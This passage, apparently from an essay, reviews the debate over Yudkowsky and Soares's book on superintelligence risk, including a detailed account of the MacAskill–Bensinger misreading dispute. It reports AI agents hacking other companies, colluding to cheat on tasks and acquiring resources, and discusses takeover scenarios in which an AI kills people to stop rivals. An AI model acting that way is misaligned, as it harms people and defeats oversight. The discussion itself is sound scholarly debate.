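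Arnold answers that Sable improves about as much as one would expect if present trends continued. He thinks a company would try a new model on a few chips and then on many more, and he would be surprised if companies increased the number only slowly. The argument is reasonable, but it is Arnold's own, and it explains only a jump in computing power, not why the people watching Sable would miss the change in its thinking.

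Apart from the story, the book offers very little evidence that the danger would arrive overnight. Piper also considers this the weakest part of the authors' case. The case can stand without it, since the authors' defenders say the core argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. But readers who finish the story convinced that there will be no useful warning got that idea from its plot.

Other parts of the plot now have real counterparts. In an anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien recount how AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet, hacked other companies, and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Anyone who doubted that an AI's copies would cooperate can now examine a real case. Linß was disturbed by how much of Sable's story resembled reality. Such events make the early chapters of the story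 more believable but help little in judging its ending.

### Contempt for other researchers

Transformer's reviewer thinks the authors are at their sharpest when they criticise AI developers. The authors quote plans such as "We'll make them care about truth, and then we'll be okay" and comment that these "are not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem". They have a reason to mock this plan, since it doesn't say how to make an AI care about truth or how to check whether it does. But people often summarise detailed plans carelessly, so how a developer sounds is weak evidence of how much work the developer has done.

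The authors' comparison of alignment researchers to alchemists partly passes the test. Put plainly, it means that people can experiment skilfully for years without a theory that predicts what will work. But it also implies that the researchers are deluded, and the plain version gives no reason to think so.

Collier objects to what she sees as the book's subtext. Many AI safety researchers know these arguments and reject them, and Mowshowitz summarises her complaint as being that the authors must therefore think they are idiots. He doesn't accept the complaint, and a person can think colleagues are mistaken without despising them. Collier herself calls the book "marginally less condescending" than the authors' earlier work.

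The earlier work is much easier to criticise on this point, especially part C of the 2022 list, where Yudkowsky doubts that other researchers will contribute much. Christiano thought the list was mainly rhetoric or teaching, and insulting students is a poor way to teach them. MIRI has since cut most of part C from its 2025 edition, and the technical argument is no weaker without it.

Even Arnold complains that Yudkowsky, in live conversation and comment threads, often sounds as if he is thinking "I'm talking to idiots", though Arnold has no such complaint about the book. Alexander credits Soares with tempering his co-author and thinks the book respects its readers' intelligence. Transformer's reviewer, however, found the same prose smug.

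The critics are hardly more polite. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Dave Karpf says he makes a hobby of posting hostile reactions as he reads. He calls Adam Becker's review of the book in The Atlantic "scathing" and thinks the book deserved it. Alexander, a self-described moderate, calls many common objections to AI risk "insane moon arguments".

### Alarm

Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to "halt the suicide race", and Penguin, their book's British publisher, advertises superintelligence as a "global suicide bomb". If their thesis is right, "suicide race" is accurate, because every competitor would die whoever won. "Suicide bomb" is less accurate, because a suicide bomber intends to kill, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect.

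They are also blunt about enforcement. Transformer's reviewer thinks they describe their policies in the most shocking way possible, and could instead have pointed out that every international agreement is backed by the threat of force. Alexander would have said only that governments should follow the usual arms control playbook. He expects critics acting in bad faith to seize on the airstrikes, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* does feature the airstrikes prominently.

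The alarming version is better here, because readers who saw only a reference to a playbook might support the treaty without realising that they were accepting a risk of nuclear war.

Transformer's reviewer calls one of the book's warnings haunting. In it, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark, and every rung but the last pays five times as much as the one before. At the top, "the ladder explodes and kills everyone", and nobody knows where the top is. The authors conclude that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die".

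The ladder image works as arithmetic. Suppose the top is equally likely to be any of the next ten rungs. A company that climbs one more has a 90 percent chance of becoming much richer and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. After five rungs the chance of having killed everyone is 50 percent, and if the companies never stop, it is 100 percent. So the image explains very well why competitors might take a series of risks that nobody would accept all at once. But it assumes that the top rung is fatal and that climbers learn too little on the way up to make it safe, and readers still need the rest of the book for arguments that support those two claims.

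Yudkowsky and Soares end calmly. BJGP Life, a website for family doctors, notes that they close with C. S. Lewis's 1948 advice that if an atomic bomb is coming, it should find people "doing sensible and human things".

Some of their defenders think the critics have the wrong priorities. The writer Aella, whom Mowshowitz describes as a biased source, imagines a scientist who writes a book warning the public about an approaching asteroid. His fellow scientists complain that the book isn't very good and that the asteroid is 20 percent slower than he says. She would like more reviewers to begin by saying they are worried too.

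That is good advice for reviewers who agree about the trajectory, and Marcus more or less followed it by opening with a list of points on which he agreed with the authors. It does not answer someone who thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen. A commenter under Arnold's post adds that what people choose to criticise depends on their audience. He argues about the disagreements when he is among researchers who already share the worry, but talks about the danger with people who just think AI is cool.

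### Whether it persuades anyone

Each side believes its own manner is more persuasive. According to Alexander, the moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with companies and governments, while MIRI, which offered him "moral clarity", thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages. Piper says she has no idea who is right about public opinion.

Polls don't settle whether the book's approach persuades people. Alexander reported before the book came out that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI were against it, and most expected it to harm them personally, so the book can't have caused that hostility. The hostility might make people more receptive to the book's message, but many of them object to AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs and students cheating.

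The evidence from individual readers is encouraging for the authors but weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, the blogger cipher reports having many qualms after 49 pages, then being won over by the authors, though with several criticisms remaining. Another reader, in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, wanted a simple and clear account of Yudkowsky's case and mostly got one. People who finish a book and write about it are not typical of the public, and neither review shows whether the reader was responding to the parables or to the arguments.

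According to the authors' anniversary post, Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026. Arnold was surprised by how many people in national security endorsed it. This is fairly good evidence against some critics' fear that the title would make people in Washington shun the authors, but much weaker evidence that the authors changed anyone's vote.

The effects on donors may go in opposite directions. MIRI raised millions of dollars after the book came out, but its fundraiser offered to match the first $1.6 million, which gave people another reason to donate. In MacAskill's story, the field lost a potential donor who equated AI safety with stopping AI. If that person could have doubled philanthropic spending in the field, it may have lost more money than MIRI gained. But the donor objected to the policy itself, and a politer request to stop AI might have put them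 off just as much. This is also a single story, told by an opponent of the halt.

Yudkowsky's earlier writing drew people to the subject of AI, but not always to his side. Alexander had doubted that Harry Potter fan fiction was a good use of Yudkowsky's time, and now says he was completely wrong. He still meets students at MIT who work on AI safety and admit in private that the stories brought them to it. Yudkowsky's warnings also helped bring several founders of leading AI companies to the subject, and Transformer's reviewer suggests that they found the power he described intoxicating.

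Arnold draws a different lesson from the same history. He says Yudkowsky and Soares spent about eight years toning down their message because people told them they were bad at public relations. In their view, the result was that OpenAI co-opted effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and started a race that made the world much more dangerous. But one of OpenAI's founders had been an avid reader of Yudkowsky before he toned down his message, so the episode hardly shows that restraint was the mistake.

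An experiment could answer the question about parables. Researchers could give a random half of the participants the parables of the gods and Mink, give the other half matching passages from *The Problem*, and then ask everyone how likely disaster is and why. With 500 people in each half and estimates that typically varied by about 30 percentage points, a 4-point gap between the averages would be roughly twice the typical difference due to chance. Critics would have good evidence of rhetorical excess if the parables raised people's estimates but left them no better able to explain the reasons.

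## Check whether each side represented the other fairly

Several critics of the book have attacked claims that Yudkowsky and Soares did not make, and some of its defenders have done the same to the critics. Anyone who follows the debate through one side's summaries of the other may end up judging an argument that nobody holds. Four steps catch most of these errors:

1. Find the opponent's own words and quote them.
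2. Check that the summary keeps the claim's conditions, such as the book's "using anything remotely like current techniques".
3. Ask whether the opponent would accept the summary.
4. See whether the writer corrected any errors, and whether readers of the first version are likely to see the correction.

The third step is known as an ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to state an opponent's view so well that the opponent would accept it. Someone can fail this test and still be right, just as a person who misdescribes a perpetual motion machine can be right that it won't run. Opponents also sometimes reject an accurate summary because it is unflattering, so we still have to check the summary against what the opponent wrote.

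### MacAskill's review and Bensinger's reply

MacAskill's review of the book had more than 100,000 views on X. The problem was in one paragraph about policy, where he quoted the book's demand that "it must become illegal for AI companies to charge ahead" as they have been doing. He called the proposal extremely unlikely to happen, and possibly harmful if governments carried it out badly, since stopping the leading companies would give slower ones time to catch up. He added that it "distracts from the suite of concrete technical and governance agendas" that people could be pursuing.

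Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen", where "it" is the building of AI that threatens the whole world. Bensinger hedged this with "as far as I can tell", but went on to attribute to MacAskill several optimistic beliefs and the view that government monitoring of computing power is a bad idea.

Three people who know the field well objected. Ryan Greenblatt asked for a citation on monitoring and said that MacAskill's "governance agendas" presumably include some monitoring. Buck Shlegeris called the summary "extremely misleading and unfair" because MacAskill was describing weaknesses in the book's argument, not recommending that anyone rush. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disliked the review and agreed that the disputed paragraph, taken literally, implies a "kind of crazy worldview". But he thought MacAskill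 very probably meant only that an immediate worldwide ban using crude tools won't happen and could easily backfire.

The rest of the review supports the objectors. MacAskill wrote that "the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important". He also suggested that people who wanted to ban something could ban particular kinds of AI, such as systems trained on long tasks. Bensinger quoted that suggestion in his reply, so he had seen evidence that MacAskill did not reject every restriction.

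Bensinger also based his reading on MacAskill's description of people aligning an AI slightly below their own level and using it to help align the next. He thought this sounded like a proposal to advance as fast as possible. But the description contains no timetable, and the process would work the same way if governments imposed a five-year pause between each AI and the next.

MacAskill's earlier work would also have helped. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), published in March 2025, six months before the book, argued that people should expect very rapid technological development even if computing power stopped growing and AIs did not speed up their own improvement. Bensinger later explained that he still partly thought of MacAskill as he used to be, mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes. This impression has some basis. An 80,000 Hours interviewer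 asked MacAskill about an article from about five years earlier in which he doubted that people now live at an especially important time. But the interviewer also asked for his current view, and MacAskill later cited the interview as evidence that he expects AI progress to accelerate.

### MacAskill's correction

MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him, in the ways the three objectors had described.

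| What Bensinger attributed to him | His answer |
|---|---|
| Governments should let the race continue | He denies this, and wants them to be able to slow AI down in future |
| AIs that do AI research won't speed up progress too much | He expects "massive acceleration", though less than some forecasters do |
| Governments shouldn't monitor computing power | He "definitely" disagrees, and wants society to have more options |
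| Whoever builds superintelligence will use it wisely | He expects people to ruin the future even if alignment succeeds |
| Humanity should put all its eggs in one basket | He thinks the book comes closer to advising that |
| Companies should build superintelligence as fast as possible | He denies this, and has written about the need to slow an intelligence explosion |

He accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that his sentence about governing computing power was poorly worded. He also had some sympathy with the complaint that his review did not sound alarmed enough. Bensinger had said he would have felt "dramatically more positive" about the review if it had included one more sentence about the value of being able to slow down.

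MacAskill also admitted that he is unsure whether faster AI development at present is good or bad, and that he leans towards thinking it mildly good, which makes Bensinger's mistake more understandable. He argues that if AIs begin to automate AI research sooner, a shortage of chips will limit how fast they improve, giving society longer to react. He doesn't want companies to race all the way to superintelligence, but he doesn't share MIRI's wish to stop them now.

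Bensinger put a notice at the top of his post after Habryka's comment, and added another when MacAskill replied. Bensinger told Shlegeris that he had been "overconfident in my main guess", though he didn't think the right interpretation would have been easy to reach. He also said he should have put dilemmas to MacAskill instead of guessing at his whole view. He still thought MacAskill had been "unvirtuously cagey". Shlegeris disputed this, and MacAskill said he hadn't intended to be cagey.

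Bensinger's colleague Max Harms read a draft of the reply and warned that readers would think MIRI was attacking a straw man. He didn't press the point because he assumed Bensinger knew things about MacAskill's position that he didn't, and he later apologised to MacAskill. Sending MacAskill the summary before publication would probably have prevented the error.

Bensinger's notices appear where readers of his post will see them, but MacAskill's clarification is in forum comments, so many people who saw his review on X have probably never read it.

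### Whether MacAskill misrepresented the book

Bensinger also complained that MacAskill had misrepresented MIRI "a dozen different ways", and that hardly anyone seemed to care. The complaint is partly justified.

MacAskill gets at least one important point right when he writes that Yudkowsky sees "little or no value" in a gradual approach to superintelligence. Bensinger holds much the same view. He says slower progress would not meaningfully improve the odds of survival, and compares it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

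MacAskill's account of the evolution analogy is more doubtful, as Jeremy Gillen argued. Before criticizing it, Gillen spent a day writing the best version of MacAskill's argument he could, then looked for places where he disagreed. He said his guess about what MacAskill had missed was quite likely to be wrong, because he had read little of MacAskill's other work. When a reader called the title of his post unreasonably aggressive, he changed it.

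In his later reply, MacAskill gave a summary of the book that GPT-5 Pro had written from the text at his request, to keep his own biases out. According to this summary, the book argues that building a superhuman AI "would be predictably fatal for humanity". The summary leaves out the conditions about present techniques and present understanding, which *IABIED Book Review* includes when it quotes the thesis. The book's title leaves them out too, so the mistake is easy to make, but it matters because MacAskill's main disagreement with the book is about how much techniques will improve before anyone builds a superintelligence.

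Shlegeris similarly asked AI models to compare Bensinger's summary with the review, and their responses described the summary as inaccurate and unfair. He recommends running this kind of check before publishing. It takes little effort, but GPT-5 Pro's summary shows that an AI with no stake in the argument can also leave out a condition.

### Four misreadings of the book

While working out what MacAskill had meant, Habryka described the book's proposal as banning anyone from having more than eight GPUs. One person replied that this was a straw man and predicted that many others would make the same mistake. The suggested threshold for international monitoring is eight of the best chips of 2024, and supervised sites could hold far more. "Ban" is therefore wrong for a company that runs a data centre, but nearly right for a private person, who could not keep nine such chips at home under the proposal.

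The treaty's supporters sometimes use the word themselves. Someone who helped write the relevant online material said it would be "not so bad" to have to ban the best consumer GPUs, as long as laptops stayed legal, and expected the treaty to control some of the desktop chips that Nvidia sells for AI work. The subject came up because a reader had objected to the material's comparison of Nvidia's H100 with ordinary consumer processors, which made the restricted chips look very remote from anything people own. The writer partly defended the comparison, but agreed that an H100 is probably less than ten times better than a top consumer GPU, and said the text now had a clear footnote.

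Gary Marcus mistook the indifference that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from AI for malice. He summarised their book's second premise as the claim that any AI smarter than people "will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans", and objected that existing AIs have shown no malice. Mowshowitz replies that Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to destroy people because they are in the way, as people destroy many things they have nothing against. Mowshowitz is right about the motive, but Marcus is partly right that an AI would set out to kill people, because Yudkowsky and Soares also think it might do so deliberately, without hatred, to stop them from building a rival. Marcus more clearly misstated the first premise as the claim that superintelligence "will inevitably come". Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for a halt because they think people can still prevent it.

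Other critics have taken the claim that evidence from earlier AIs is insufficient to mean that it is irrelevant. In Collier's account, the authors think that studying current AIs can teach people nothing about superintelligence. Christiano came close to this reading in 2022 when he complained that Yudkowsky slides into saying people can't learn "anything" about alignment before the first critical try. A later commenter thought changing "anything" to "enough" would bring the sentence closer to Yudkowsky's position. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, told Collier he was surprised that she had not passed the authors' ideological Turing test.

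Collier's reply in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* doesn't depend on that reading. She wrote that she would not think the book made a strong case for its conclusions even if she agreed with all of them. She suspected the real disagreement was about whether gradual progress gives people more than one shot. That is a fair question to ask the authors on their own terms, and the defenders didn't answer it in their correction.

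Yudkowsky and Soares are partly responsible for this confusion. According to *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, they used to argue from a fairly sudden explosion in AI ability and tried to take a broader view in the book, but they "keep sounding" as if they still hold the old view. A critic who has read them for years will naturally fill gaps in the new argument with the old one. Collier had less excuse than most, because Yudkowsky had told her before publication that his case did not need the explosion.

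The fourth misreading is that the authors present doom as a foregone conclusion. Mowshowitz attributes it to a thread on X by Zach Robinson, who was head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. The claim fails the second step, because the thesis begins with "if" and the authors write that the situation "is not hopeless". Kelsey Piper accepts only about half of the book's reasoning, but she keeps the condition when she summarises it in The Argument, writing that the authors argue AI will end life on Earth if the companies building it "succeed".

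Robinson had some excuse, since Yudkowsky had called survival "unattainable" in 2022 and has put the chance of disaster at over 99 percent. Robinson also wrote that the evidence for imminent existential risk is "far from airtight". That is a reasonable criticism of the book, which Harms of MIRI admits doesn't show that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone.

Mowshowitz does not treat Robinson very fairly either. He links the thread to a strategy of seeking respectability, power and donations. He also questions whether Robinson has read the book, and reports that Robinson did not respond to that question. Robinson's two positions are a good reason to check his claims but are not evidence of why he made them.

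### Conditions that the defenders dropped

MacAskill asked readers to suppose that the first superintelligence wants only paperclips but dislikes risk. He suggested that it might prefer a guaranteed salary for working with people to a risky takeover attempt. Mowshowitz took him to be saying that people will stay in control because AIs "will be risk averse", but MacAskill had only described a kind of AI that might be safe despite having the wrong goals.

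In this argument, risk aversion means that each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the last. If an AI values resources at their square root, a certain 100 units are worth 10 to it. An even chance of 200 units or nothing is worth

0.5 × √200 ≈ 7.1

so it takes the certain 100, although the two offers are equal on average. Harms had objected that "risk-averse" was the wrong term for this. Someone who was writing a paper on the idea with MacAskill explained that economists use it in just this way, and Harms accepted the correction.

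Harms then made a better objection, which addressed the claim MacAskill had made. For an AI that people might later replace, accepting a salary could be a bigger gamble than rebelling. MacAskill's co-author agreed that risk aversion makes an AI cooperate only if it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. The co-author expects moderately powerful AIs to think so, but thinks extremely powerful ones would be more confident of winning.

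Shlegeris thinks MIRI staff are particularly prone to hearing a stronger claim than the one someone made. If someone says that things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, the staff hear a plan that guarantees success. If someone says that an argument for disaster ignores a counterargument, the staff hear a claim that everything will be fine. But a person can find fault with an argument for disaster and still think the danger is serious. By Shlegeris's account, MacAskill thinks that AI companies are reckless and that the chance of an AI takeover is perhaps 5 percent, a risk MacAskill considers far too high.

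He also thinks they respond to what they suspect a criticism is meant to achieve rather than what it says. Bensinger's explanation of his own mistake supports this. He thought MacAskill had used the phrase "enormously important" to show that he was not a complete sceptic, and so give his criticism of the book more force. Bensinger thought the phrase might politely describe a risk of 1 in 10,000, but even the bottom of MacAskill's stated range, 1 percent, is a hundred times higher.

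One well-documented case can't show how common the habit is, although Shlegeris used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares and has seen many such arguments. The critics who took "this work won't be enough" to mean "this work can't help" made the same kind of mistake in the other direction.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano in effect doubts that Yudkowsky could describe alignment researchers' views well enough to pass as one of them. He says that Yudkowsky's 2022 list does not engage "meaningfully with the most serious hopes" for solving the problem, and that in item 11 Yudkowsky attacks a plan unlike the one people have in mind. He allows that the list may not have been meant to engage with those hopes, but thinks Yudkowsky needed to do so before estimating the chance of doom or complaining that nobody else had written such a list. Christiano also misread Yudkowsky's doubt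 about whether imitating human thought would be safe as a doubt about whether it would be powerful.

### Who answered the best objections

Shlegeris objects that the world will have changed a great deal before anyone builds a superintelligence, and this is among the hardest objections for the book's authors to answer. Mowshowitz responded that he did not see Shlegeris say what the changes would be. But Shlegeris had named some in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, such as longer practice at getting AIs to do what people want. Although the book did not persuade him, Shlegeris would happily recommend it to a general audience.

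Mowshowitz took more care with Marcus, whose premises he rewrote one by one. He spent less time on unnamed people who think that superintelligences would "freely choose to love humans". Refuting them would be easy and would not address Shlegeris's or MacAskill's arguments. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of his round-up, Mowshowitz appears to have told one reviewer that his reaction "was a miss in at least some ways".

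Bensinger answered many of MacAskill's points at length, including those on the evolution analogy and gradual progress. After reading the answers, MacAskill said that none of them really supported the claim that a takeover is overwhelmingly likely. He still saw no case for the book's level of confidence and said he was unlikely to respond further.

Among the book's defenders, Harms changed his mind the most. He credited MacAskill with persuading him that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic, and said he was embarrassed by his earlier mistake. He thinks Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of the risk is far too low, but he began his reply by calling the reviewer smart, substantive and "clearly engaging in good faith", and told people to read the review.

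Bensinger changed his mind about what MacAskill believed, but his views on AI didn't change. He agreed with Shlegeris that critics may reasonably attack the strong claim that Yudkowsky and Soares chose to emphasise, even if policy doesn't depend on it. He asked critics to put more emphasis on the claims they share with MIRI, especially in reviews that reach 100,000 people.

Harms found that he basically agreed with MacAskill's clarified position, that people should try every measure that helps, as long as those measures include actually shutting down advanced training runs. He worried that MacAskill wasn't pushing for that.
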